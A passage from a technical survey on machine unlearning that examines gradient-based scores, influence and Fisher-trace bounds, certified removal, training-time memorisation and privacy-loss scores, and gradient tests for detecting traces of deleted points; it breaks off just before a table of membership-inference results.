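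One direct way to obtain them is to store a full gradient for every point in the batch. At four bytes per number, one gradient of a model with a billion parameters takes 4 gigabytes, so a batch of 64 points takes 256 gigabytes. The other is to process the points one at a time and keep only a running total of the squares. This needs little memory, but it takes 64 separate passes, each too small to use parallel hardware well.

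### The theorem and its gap

Let $g_1,\dots,g_m$ be the gradients of the $m$ forgotten points and $\bar g$ their average. Becker and Liebig prove that

$$\|\bar g\|^2\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|g_i\|^2=\operatorname{tr}\hat{\mathcal I}_F$$

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each parameter $k$ separately:

$$\Big(\sum_i 1\cdot g_{ik}\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_i 1^2\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_{ik}^2\Big)=m\sum_i g_{ik}^2$$

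Dividing by $m^2$ and summing over all parameters gives the theorem. Taking reciprocals reverses the inequality, so the efficacy score is at most $1/\|\bar g\|^2$ whenever the average gradient is not zero.

Expanding a square shows how much the bound leaves out:

$$\frac1m\sum_i\|g_i-\bar g\|^2=\frac1m\sum_i\|g_i\|^2-\|\bar g\|^2$$

The left side is the variance of the per-example gradients, added over all parameters. The bound equals the score if all the gradients are identical, which is always true of a single point. It gets looser as the gradients disagree, as two pairs of gradients with the same lengths illustrate:

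| Gradients | Fisher trace | Average gradient | Variance | Score | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (3, 1) | 9.5 | (3, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| (3, 0) and (−3, 1) | 9.5 | (0, 0.5) | 9.25 | 0.105 | 4 |

In the second pair, the large components cancel and the bound is 38 times the score.

Training produces this kind of cancellation, because the gradients of all the training points add up to zero at a minimum of the loss. In the earlier example of nine 0s and one 10, the trained model has nine gradients of 1 and one of $-9$. The score for the whole dataset is $1/9$, but the average gradient is zero, so there is no finite bound. For a small random sample of $m$ points, the squared average gradient at a minimum is typically about $1/m$ of the trace, so the bound is roughly $m$ times the score. This makes bounds for forget sets of different sizes hard to compare.

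In Becker and Liebig's experiment on MNIST digits, the bounds were about an order of magnitude above the scores. If the factor was ten, nine tenths of the trace was variance, which the bound leaves out. All the forgotten images came from one class, so their gradients were probably more alike than those of a random sample.

Becker and Liebig also report that the bound preserved the shapes of the score distributions and the relations between them. They observed this in distributions over 20 networks, and the theorem does not guarantee that the bound will order two individual models as the score does. Suppose model A has the second pair of gradients above and model B has the gradient (1, 0) for both points. Model A is better by the score (0.105 against 1), but model B is better by the bound (1 against 4).

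Unlearning can also change how much the gradients cancel. A network retrained without any 3s gives the label 3 a probability near zero for every forgotten 3, so their gradients share a large component and the bound should be fairly tight. The gradients may cancel much more in the original network, in which case the bound would make retraining appear to lower the score more than it did.

### Does the bound save time?

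Becker and Liebig count one gradient computation for the bound and one per forgotten point for the score, but a backward pass over a batch still has to process every point in it. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, counts the operations for $m$ points in a network with $n$ layers of width $p$, and both the average gradient and $m$ separate passes take on the order of $mnp^2$. Separate passes are much slower in practice because they lose the parallelism of a batch, so the bound still saves time.

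Goodfellow also shows how to get the exact norms from a single batched pass. Take one fully connected layer and one point. Let $a$ be the layer's input and $d$ the gradient of the point's loss with respect to the layer's output. The derivative for the weight that connects input $k$ to output $l$ is $a_kd_l$, so

$$\sum_{k,l}(a_kd_l)^2=\|a\|^2\,\|d\|^2$$

With $a=(1,2)$ and $d=(3,1)$, the four derivatives are 3, 1, 6 and 2. Their squares add to 50, which is $5\times10$. The backward pass has already computed both vectors, so the norms add only about $mnp$ operations. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the method squares 2,000 numbers per point instead of a million. Adding over layers and averaging over points then gives the exact Fisher trace.

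*Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) applies the same factorisation to private training, which has to limit the length of each point's gradient. The factorisation requires each point's loss to depend only on that point, so it fails if batch normalisation mixes the points during the pass. Becker and Liebig's network had only fully connected layers, which Goodfellow's method covers, so they could have computed the exact score in about the time the bound took.

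Language models are harder because they apply the same weights to every token. The gradient of one text is then a sum over its $T$ tokens, and its squared norm is

$$\Big\|\sum_t a_td_t^\top\Big\|^2=\sum_{t,r}(a_t^\top a_r)(d_t^\top d_r)$$

*Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) notes that the memory this formula needs grows with the square of the text's length. For 2,048 tokens, each table of inner products has about 4.2 million entries. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so building its gradient directly would take less memory.

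The triangle inequality avoids both calculations:

$$\Big\|\sum_t a_td_t^\top\Big\|\le\sum_t\|a_t\|\,\|d_t\|$$

This upper bound needs only two lengths per token, but it ignores any cancellation between tokens. If 1,024 tokens contribute equally long, mutually perpendicular gradients, the bound is 32 times too high. Roulet and Agarwala instead suggest squaring each token's contribution before adding. The result can be above the true squared norm if the tokens cancel each other, or below it if they reinforce each other. Multiplying the result by $T$ gives an upper bound, by the same inequality that proves Becker and Liebig's theorem.

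Exact calculation is often practical even for language models. Roulet and Agarwala averaged the squared per-example gradients of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and peak memory hardly changed. For long texts, a layer's inputs can take up more memory than the separate gradients, so the software can reuse that space for the gradients. In the other kinds of network they tested, memory use at most doubled, though running time sometimes rose substantially. In *ZEMA*, Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026) computed the variance of per-example gradients while training a language model with 162 million parameters. With a direct implementation, each training step took 1.59 times as long as with AdamW, a standard optimiser, but an optimised version took only 4.6% longer than AdamW.

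### Bounds in the other direction

A large average gradient guarantees a large Fisher trace and hence a low efficacy score, which Becker and Liebig regard as good. The trace can also be large when the average gradient is small, because large gradients from different points can cancel. Kleiman and colleagues skipped points with small gradients, and a bound could justify this only if it limited each point's gradient norm from above.

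Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, derive such a limit to speed up training by choosing points with large gradients more often. The gradient at a layer's output equals the error at the end of the network, carried back through the later layers. Let $J$ be the matrix that carries it back, and $\|J\|$ the most by which $J$ can stretch a vector. For cross-entropy, the error is $p-y$, the predicted probabilities minus the label, so the gradient norm for that layer's weights is at most $\|a\|\,\|J\|\,\|p-y\|$. Katharopoulos and Fleuret replace the first two factors with $\rho$, their largest product over all layers and points. For a network with $L$ layers,

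$$\|\nabla\ell_i\|\le L\rho\,\|p_i-y_i\|$$

Only the last factor differs between points, and computing it takes only a forward pass. Katharopoulos and Fleuret expected the other factors to vary little, because initialisation and normalisation keep the signals in a network at similar sizes. To test this while training an image classifier on CIFAR-100, they compared sampling probabilities based on the bound with those based on the true gradient norm. Over 16,384 comparisons, the squared errors totalled 0.002 for the bound and 0.017 for probabilities based on the loss.

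The result supports using the error to rank points within one network. It does not provide a usable limit on their gradients, because Katharopoulos and Fleuret needed only proportions to choose points and never had to compute $\rho$. That constant can be very large, since $\|J\|$ may be as high as 1,024 if each of ten later layers can double a signal. It also differs between models, so without $\rho$, comparing the errors before and after unlearning shows how the fit changed but not how the gradient norms changed.

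Even an exact gradient norm limits influence only in combination with the curvature. If $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the average training loss in any direction, and is positive, the inverse Hessian can stretch a vector by at most $1/\mu$. Self-influence therefore satisfies

$$\text{SI}(z)=\frac1n\,\nabla\ell_z^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z\le\frac{\|\nabla\ell_z\|^2}{n\mu}$$

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) uses a similar bound for linear models. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the parameters, the estimated parameter change is at most the gradient norm divided by $\lambda(n-1)$.

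These inequalities bound the influence estimate, which may itself be wrong. In the earlier regression example, the bound on self-influence is 0.0004 for A, the isolated point, and 0.25 for B, which shares its input with nine other points. Both bounds hold for the estimates, but removing A raises its loss by 2.0. Computing the true change in the parameter requires the curvature without A.

### Certified removal

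Curvature on the retain set also makes it possible to check an unlearned model without retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, study linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on the squared parameters. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some positive $\mu$ in every direction and at every setting of the parameters. The retain loss $\mathcal L_R$ then has a single minimum $\hat\theta_R$, and any other parameters $\theta$ satisfy

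$$\|\theta-\hat\theta_R\|\le\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L_R(\theta)\|}{\mu}$$

This holds because the gradient is zero at $\hat\theta_R$, and its component along the straight line from $\hat\theta_R$ to $\theta$ grows by at least $\mu$ per unit of distance. The gradient's norm at $\theta$ is therefore at least $\mu$ times the distance between the two points.

Guo and colleagues call the remaining retain-set gradient the gradient residual. It is a single average over the retain set, so computing it doesn't require a separate gradient for each point. In the ten-number example, the retain set contains only 0s and the curvature is 1. The original model at $\theta=1$ has a residual of 1, and the full-data influence update reduces both the parameter and the residual to 0.1. In both cases, the residual equals the distance to the retrained model at $\theta=0$.

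To remove a point, Guo and colleagues apply the retain-set version of the influence formula, which amounts to one step of Newton's method. The step is exact for squared loss but leaves a residual for other losses, such as that of logistic regression. For inputs no longer than 1, they bound the residual of the total loss, rather than the average, by

$$\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2(n-1)}$$

Here $C$ is the largest possible gradient norm of one point's loss, $\gamma$ limits how fast that loss's second derivative can change, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. For logistic regression, $C=1$ and $\gamma=1/4$. With 10,001 training points, the bound is 1 for $\lambda=0.01$ but 10,000 for $\lambda=0.0001$.

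A second bound uses the actual data. Let $v$ be the change in the parameters and $X$ the matrix whose rows are the retained inputs. The residual arises because the Hessian changes along the step. Each point contributes to this change through its second derivative, which can change by at most $\gamma\|v\|$. Applying this limit to all points at once gives

$$\text{residual}\le\gamma\,\|X\|\,\|v\|\,\|Xv\|$$

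The factor $\|X\|$ is the most that $X$ can stretch a vector, and a standard iterative method computes it. Computing the last factor takes one matrix multiplication. The calculation uses all the retained data but doesn't require a separate gradient or Hessian for each point. In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case one but still far above the true residual.

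A small residual does not by itself guarantee privacy. Suppose a training point is the only one that affects a certain parameter, and retraining without it would leave that parameter at exactly zero. After an approximate removal, even a tiny non-zero value would reveal that the point had been in the training data. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the training loss, which shifts the minimum enough to hide the residual. If the coefficients of this term have standard deviation $\sigma$, the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee holds as long as the residual bounds of all removals so far add up to no more than

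$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}$$

With $\sigma=10$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the limit is about 2.3. Once the total exceeds the limit, the owner has to retrain from scratch.

Stronger noise and a stronger penalty allow more removals but make the model less accurate. In a scene-classification task, supporting more than 10,000 removals lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. On the handwritten digits, oddly shaped images required the largest updates and typical ones the smallest, so removing unusual points used up more of the limit.

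### Why the guarantee does not extend to deep networks

The distance bound requires curvature in every direction. For example, suppose a linear model with two parameters is trained on a retained point with input $(1,0)$ and label 0, and a forgotten point with input $(0,1)$ and label 5. Training on both gives the parameters $(0,5)$, while retraining from $(0,0)$ on the retained point alone leaves them at $(0,0)$. The original model's residual is still zero because the second parameter has no effect on the retained point, so the model passes the residual test without having forgotten anything.

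A penalty would fix the problem in this example by pulling the second parameter toward zero. The resulting gradient, divided by the curvature of the penalty, would equal the distance to the retrained model. In deep networks, however, the penalty is often too weak to outweigh the negative curvature that Schioppa and colleagues found.

Large networks that fit all their training data resemble the example without a penalty. In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) prove that at a perfect fit, a broad class of unlearning updates based on loss gradients, including influence functions, only adds noise. They instead propose finding the simplest model that fits the retain set, and search for it using the gradients of the model's outputs, which do not become zero when the errors do. In the example, the output gradient for the retained point is $(1,0)$,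 so changing the second parameter does not affect its prediction. Choosing the smallest parameters then gives $(0,0)$, the retrained model.

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) suggests that proofs for convex losses could extend to some non-convex ones. This would require the minimum after removal to stay in the same valley as the original, and the loss to be strongly convex throughout that valley. But the guarantee would apply only to the minimum in that valley, and retraining from scratch may end in a different valley.

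Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by applying their method only to a linear classifier on top of a deep network. This works if the network was trained on public data that nobody will ask to delete. If the network was trained on private data, that training must be differentially private, and its $\varepsilon$ adds to the classifier's. On photographs of house numbers, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy at $\varepsilon\approx0.1$, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

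Other guarantees for deep networks rely on noise instead of a measured gradient. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) limit the length of the original model's parameter vector, then train further on the retain set, limiting each gradient and adding noise at every step. The limits control how far this run can be from one that starts with a retrained model, and the noise hides the remaining difference. The proof makes no assumptions about the shape of the loss. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes noisy fine-tuning as the usual approach for non-convex losses. But these guarantees apply only to models unlearned with the prescribed procedure, so an evaluator cannot use them to check models unlearned in other ways.

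The guarantees can also be too weak to be informative. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) estimated lower bounds on the true $\varepsilon$ for several certified methods. For one that limits the parameters and adds noise, the estimate was about zero even when the certified value was 100,000, which permits probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{100{,}000}$. Either the method removed far more of the data's influence than its guarantee required, or the audit was too weak to detect what remained. The gap between the estimated and certified values was much smaller for convex losses.

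## Do gradients recorded during training say more than the gradient at the end?

At a perfect fit, every training point has a zero gradient, whether or not the model depends on it. Earlier in training the gradients were not zero, and they shaped the final parameters. Scores that sum or sample these earlier gradients therefore contain information that the final gradient lacks. They can predict how hard a point will be to remove. But they cannot measure what an unlearning method has left behind, because they describe only the original training run.

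### Why the effect adds up while the gradient shrinks

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ that starts at 0 and one training point with loss $\frac12(\theta-2)^2$. With a step size of 0.1, each gradient step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 2. The gradient norm starts at 2 and falls to about 0.00005 after 100 steps. The steps add up to about 2, which is everything the model learned from the point.

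Adding up the gradient norms is less reliable, because several points can move the same parameter in opposite directions. In the earlier regression example, A is an isolated point that the model fits closely, and B shares its input with nine points that have a different label. Both parameters start at 0, and training uses the summed loss with a step size of 0.1. After 20 steps, the gradient norms add up to 17.7 for A and 10.1 for B, which correctly ranks A above B. After 100 steps, the totals are 21.6 and 50.5, which reverses the ranking. By then A's gradient is close to its final value of 0.02, but B's stays at about 0.5 because the model never fits B's label. B's gradient keeps adding to its total even though the other nine points cancel its effect on the parameter.

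### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which credits a training point $z$ with the fall in another point's loss at each step that uses $z$. If training uses one point at a time, the credits of all training points add up exactly to the total fall in that loss. For small steps, the credit is approximately a product of gradients:

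$$\text{TracIn}(z,t)=\sum_{s\,:\,z\,\in\,\text{batch }s}\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta_s)^\top\nabla\ell_t(\theta_s)$$

Here $s$ counts the steps, $\eta_s$ is the step size and $B$ is the batch size. Setting $t=z$ gives a version of self-influence that is a weighted sum of squared gradient norms. In the one-parameter example, this sum is 2.1, close to the true fall in loss of 2.

If every batch contains ten identical copies of the point, each copy gets a tenth of the credit, 0.21, even though removing one copy would not change the trained model. Garima and colleagues regard this as an advantage over influence functions, which assign each copy almost no influence even if the copies matter together. The credit is more useful when someone asks to delete every copy of an address, but it overstates the retained influence of a single copy.

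Storing the parameters at every step is impractical, so the usual version sums over a few saved checkpoints. Garima and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the training labels to the most likely wrong class. They used a checkpoint from every 30th pass over the data. The network fitted 99.6% of the labels, so it must have fitted nearly all the wrong ones. Ranking the images by TracIn self-influence still put more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of the list, while influence functions put fewer than 50% there. Both methods used only the last layer.

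On MNIST, where the sum over every step could also be computed, a single checkpoint from the middle of training correlated better with this full sum than the last checkpoint did. The explanation given is that the loss flattens late in training, which leaves only small gradients. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

TracIn also treats each training step in isolation. It omits the factor $I-\eta H_t$ in the recursion by Schioppa and colleagues, which accounts for how later training amplifies or reduces the effects of earlier steps.

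A training point's influence on other points can change sign during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to predict the features of animals and plants. Training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt once it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern. In the Pythia language models, the influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern grew for about 30,000 steps and then fell. Lee and colleagues point out that opposite contributions may cancel in a sum such as TracIn. Contributions to self-influence can't cancel, because each is based on a squared norm, which is never negative.

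### Scores from early in training

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for training images they could discard without harming accuracy. Their GraNd score is a point's gradient norm at a chosen step, averaged over several training runs. Their EL2N score leaves out the sensitivity factor and averages only the length of the error $p-y$. They justify GraNd by proving that removing a point from one step changes how fast any other point's loss falls by at most a constant times the removed point's gradient norm. A low score therefore limits the point's effect on that step, but a high score does not guarantee any effect, since large gradients may cancel.

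EL2N scores computed after a few passes over the data and averaged over ten runs made it possible to discard half of CIFAR-10 without lowering test accuracy. Gradient norms from early in a single run did not work well.

The original paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this and found that discarding images by this score was no better than discarding them at random. The reason is clear in a linear classifier, where the gradient norm is the length of the error times the length of the input. Before training, the error is about the same for every image, so the score mostly ranks images by the size of their pixel values. Kirsch traced the original result to a software bug that loaded the latest checkpoint when the checkpoint at step 0 was requested, so the networks presented as untrained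 had already been trained. Paul and colleagues have since withdrawn the claim.

### Adding up the loss

Newer work compares such scores with a direct measure of memorisation. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines it as the change in the probability that a trained model gives a point its training label:

$$\text{mem}(z)=\Pr_{\theta\sim\mu_D}[\theta\text{ labels }z\text{ correctly}]-\Pr_{\theta\sim\mu_{D\setminus z}}[\theta\text{ labels }z\text{ correctly}]$$

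This is retained influence measured by accuracy, and estimating it takes many training runs. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, propose a much cheaper estimate, the point's loss summed over training. Training computes these losses anyway. They compared the sum with published memorisation scores, and the table gives the correlations:

| Training images | Loss at the end | Loss summed over training |
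|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, all | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorised | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet, all | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, 50,000 most memorised | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The summed loss did better in every row, but it was poor at ranking the most memorised images among themselves. It mainly measures how long the network takes to learn an image. The network quickly learns images that resemble many others, and would label them correctly without training on them, but it takes longer to learn unusual images.

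Ravikumar and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about training, that a group's average summed loss gives an upper limit on its average memorisation. A low sum is therefore evidence against strong memorisation, but a high sum can also come from a wrong label that the network never fits.

*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, a follow-up by the same group (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues), sums gradients with respect to the input pixels instead of the parameters. These gradients rise, peak and decline during training, and stopping when the network's weight norm peaks makes the estimate about ten times faster to compute than summing the loss. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) scores a point by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its loss over training. Among the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the highest scores,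 61% were vulnerable to a strong membership inference test.

How much a point adds to what the model already knows also depends on the gradients of other points. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, define a score that takes them into account. With $g_j$ for the gradient of point $j$ at one step,

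$$\text{GNQ}_j=g_j^\top\Big(\sum_{k\ne j}g_kg_k^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}g_j$$

This has the form $h/(1-h)$, where $h$ is a leverage computed from gradients instead of inputs. It is large when a gradient is long and points in a direction that few other gradients share. Its sum over training determines an upper limit on the information that the final model holds about whether the point was in the training data. Abdelghafar and colleagues compute it from inner products within each batch, which made training GPT-2, a small language model, only about 12% slower.

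In one experiment, GPT-2 was fine-tuned on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd falsehoods, then prompted with the first 12 tokens of selected sentences. It completed the 20 highest-scoring sentences word for word, compared with 5 of 20 randomly chosen sentences in one trial and 9 of 20 in another. All 20 top-scoring sentences were falsehoods, which were generally easier to extract, so part of the scores' success came from separating falsehoods from facts.

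### Per-instance privacy losses

The most direct link between recorded gradients and unlearning comes from Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*. They use gradient norms from training to bound the difference between models trained with and without a point. They measure this difference by the Rényi divergence, which describes how easily someone could tell samples of one distribution from samples of another:

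$$D_\alpha(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\nu}\left[\left(\frac{\mu(\theta)}{\nu(\theta)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of models trained with the point, and $\nu$ is the distribution of models trained without it. The ratio is how many times as likely a particular model is under $\mu$ as under $\nu$. If the distributions are identical, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is 0. Raising the order $\alpha$, which is greater than 1, gives more weight to models that are much more likely under $\mu$. For two normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the divergence is $\alpha d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the means are one standard deviation apart, the divergence is 1 at order 2 and 4 at order 8.

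The bound applies to noisy gradient descent, which adds random normal noise to the gradient at every step. If a batch includes the point, the point's gradient shifts the average update, and the noise partly hides the shift. Suppose each batch adds up its points' gradients, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the point enters a batch with probability $q$. At order 2, the divergence after one step from the same parameters is

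$$\ln\left(1+q^2\left(e^{\|g\|^2/\sigma^2}-1\right)\right)$$

With $q=0.01$, this is 0.00017 when the gradient's norm equals $\sigma$ and 0.59 when the norm is $3\sigma$. A few steps with large gradients can therefore outweigh thousands with small ones, and an average of gradient norms would not reflect this.

The per-instance privacy loss adds up such terms over all $T$ steps:

$$P(z,\alpha)=\sum_{s=1}^{T}C_{s,\alpha}\,\ln\mathbb{E}_{\theta_s}\left[f_{s,\alpha}\big(\|\nabla\ell_z(\theta_s)\|\big)\right]$$

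The expectation is over the models that training might have reached by step $s$. The function $f$ grows with the gradient norm and depends on the noise and $q$. $C$ is a fixed weight. The Rényi divergence between models trained with and without $z$ is at most $P(z,\alpha)$. Since no term is negative, the bound never falls as training continues, even if later steps undo the point's effect, so it can be loose for points like B.

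### From the bound to the number of steps

To unlearn a point, Sepahvand and colleagues continue noisy training on the retain set. A result by Chien and colleagues shows that each step shrinks a bound on the divergence from the distribution that endless training on the retain set would produce, and that it shrinks by a constant factor. The number of steps that guarantees a divergence of at most $\delta$ from retrained models therefore grows with the logarithm of the privacy loss:

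$$k\ge a\ln\left(\frac{b\,P(z,4\alpha)+c\,\varepsilon}{\delta-\varepsilon'}\right)$$

The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on $\alpha$, and $a$ also depends on how smooth the loss is. The terms $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ bound, at different orders, the gap between retraining for $T$ steps and retraining forever. The target $\delta$ must be larger than $\varepsilon'$ because fine-tuning adds steps that the retrained model did not take.

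Suppose fine-tuning halves the divergence every 100 steps and the target is 1. Reaching the target takes 300 steps from a divergence of 8 and about 960 from 800. A hundredfold increase in the starting divergence therefore adds only about 660 steps.

The theorem proves only that these numbers of steps are sufficient, not that a point with a larger privacy loss requires more steps, so the ranking needs an experimental test.

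### Do the scores predict unlearning time?

Sepahvand and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They estimated privacy losses from 35 evenly spaced checkpoints of a single run. They then ranked the training images by the resulting scores and formed five forget sets of 1,000 images each, with scores that were the lowest, the highest, or around the median or one of the two quartiles.

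Next they fine-tuned on the retain set and recorded how long the model took to come within 5% of a retrained model. On CIFAR-10 they used accuracy on the forget set, a simple membership inference test and a score for detecting traces of Gaussian noise added to the forgotten images. They averaged each result over 10 runs.

Forget sets with a higher average privacy loss took longer to unlearn, with both noisy and ordinary training. The same was true on SVHN, with a small vision transformer, and with L1-sparse, an unlearning method that fine-tunes the model with a penalty that makes many parameters zero. Accuracy on retained and test images was similar for all five sets. Forget sets of 100 and 5,000 images gave the same pattern, but the differences began to disappear at 10,000, where the sets' average scores were more alike.

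Some of this pattern may come from how the experiment defines success. A retrained model probably labels most typical images correctly without having trained on them, so on a forget set of typical images the original model's accuracy is already close to the retrained model's. The gap is larger for unusual images. The time to unlearn depends partly on this initial gap, so any score that predicts which images a retrained model would get wrong should also partly predict the time to unlearn.

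Sepahvand and colleagues also measured loss barriers between a model and a retrained one. After matching up equivalent units, they drew a straight line between the two models in parameter space and computed how far the loss along it rose above a linear interpolation of the losses at its ends. Before unlearning, the barriers were larger for forget sets with higher privacy losses. After fine-tuning, they were about as large as those between two retrained models. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026), which connects models by curves and defines difficulty differently, also found larger barriers for a hard forget set than for an easy one.

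### Five cheaper substitutes

Computing the privacy losses took about 20% of training time. Sepahvand and colleagues therefore compared them with five simpler scores:

| Score | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm in mid-training | One checkpoint |
| Gradient norm at the end of training | One checkpoint |
| Average gradient norm | Gradients from all 150 passes over the data |
| Average confidence in the right label | Predictions from all 150 passes |
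| EL2N from a single run | Predictions at one mid-training checkpoint |

All five substitutes correlated strongly with the privacy losses, the average gradient norm most closely. Even the final gradient norm was good enough to sort points into broad groups of difficulty. The final gradient can still be informative because a network that has not fitted its data perfectly has larger gradients on some points than on others. However, the published comparison averages the points within 30 bins, so it does not show how well the substitutes rank individual points.

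Privacy loss was the best of four scores at finding the images that were hardest to unlearn. Sepahvand and colleagues took the 600, 1,000 or 2,000 highest-ranked images under each score, and those chosen by privacy loss took longer to unlearn than those chosen by average gradient norm, average confidence or EL2N. This is evidence that gradients recorded during training add information that a single checkpoint lacks, and that the way of combining them also matters.

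### What the theory leaves out

The theorem covers one point at a time, but the experiments removed 1,000 images together. One existing bound for groups requires a higher order $\alpha$ for each additional point, so the bound quickly becomes very large. Sepahvand and colleagues tried another bound, which compares the gradients of random batches with and without the forget set. It gave about the same value for all their forget sets, even though some sets consistently took more steps to unlearn than others. They concluded that the group bounds were too loose and used the average of the individual scores instead. That average has no guarantee for the group, and it can't account for near-duplicates.

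The theory also requires noise, which ordinary training does not add. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the bound becomes infinite for any point with a non-zero gradient. Sepahvand and colleagues therefore computed the scores for ordinary training as if a little noise were present. On SVHN, the rank correlation between scores for $\sigma=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.001$ was 0.70, and for smaller values it was 0.99. The ranking settles down because, when $\sigma$ is much smaller than the gradient norms, the logarithm in the formula cancels the exponential, and each term becomes roughly proportional to the squared gradient norm. For ordinary training, the privacy loss is close to a weighted sum of squared gradient norms and is useful only for ranking points.

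### Difficulty is not success

Whether strongly memorised points are hard to unlearn depends on the method and on the definition of success. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) predicts that they need more unlearning steps because the model usually learns them late, after more updates. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) reports the opposite for a method that raises the loss on the forget set. Adding noise to the inputs increased memorisation, and the forget-set loss then rose faster. *LoReUn* (2025) found that points that were hard to unlearn tended to have a low loss in the original model.

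These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they depend on how success is defined. Typical points are the hardest to unlearn if the model must get them wrong, because the many similar points in the retain set keep its predictions correct. They are the easiest if the model only has to match one retrained without them, which also gets them right.

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) argues for scores that predict difficulty before unlearning begins, so that developers can plan for hard requests. Developers can use privacy losses this way, but not to check whether unlearning worked, because the losses depend only on the original training run. A point's score is the same whether the model's owner then retrains from scratch, applies a faulty method or does nothing.

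A prediction can become a guarantee if it determines the unlearning procedure. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) does this for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters. Its method tracks each point's effect through noisy training and adjusts the noise to the point to be deleted. The amount of noise needed for the same guarantee varied about tenfold between points.

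## Can a gradient test detect a deleted point's trace in the unlearned model?

To check a deletion, the tester must take a measurement on the unlearned model itself and know what values that measurement takes for points the model never trained on. For example, a gradient norm of 0.02 for a photograph is strong evidence that the model trained on it if nearly all unseen photographs have norms above 1, but almost no evidence if half of them have norms below 0.02.

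### Which comparison to make

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) separates two comparisons that evaluations often merge. A privacy test uses only the unlearned model and checks whether forgotten points can be told apart from points that were never in the training data. An efficacy test takes one forgotten point at a time and compares the unlearned model with models retrained without that point.

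A method can pass the privacy test and fail the efficacy test. Suppose a retrained model would have a loss of 0.1 on an easy forgotten photograph and 2 on a hard one, while the unlearned model has the two losses swapped. As a set, its losses look just like those of fresh photographs, but neither matches the retrained model's loss on the same photograph.

The choice of forgotten points also matters, because most training points leave little trace and a random forget set therefore makes almost any method look good. Naderloui and colleagues chose points that were especially exposed. They set their test's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of never-trained points, so it would also flag 1% of forgotten points after a perfect deletion. After unlearning by a form of gradient ascent, the test flagged at least 20% of the forgotten images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 54% of the seven-word sequences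 deleted from a language model. It used only the models' outputs and needed many reference models for calibration. The tests below use gradients, and two of them need no reference models.

### Self-influence near zero

Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, used self-influence to test membership. They classify a point as a training member if its self-influence lies in a range around zero and the model labels it correctly. They choose the range using points whose membership they already know.

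In their image classifiers, self-influence clustered tightly around zero for members but could be very large for non-members. This is expected from leverage, because training on a point removes part of its error, and self-influence is computed from the remaining error. For an unseen point, the same formula estimates how much adding the point to the training data with a small weight would lower its own loss.

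Kleiman and colleagues had instead interpreted low self-influence as a sign that there was little to remove. The reliability of a low score therefore depends on the test's error rate on unseen points. The table gives percentages for ResNet-18 networks trained on 25,000 images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates for members and non-members.

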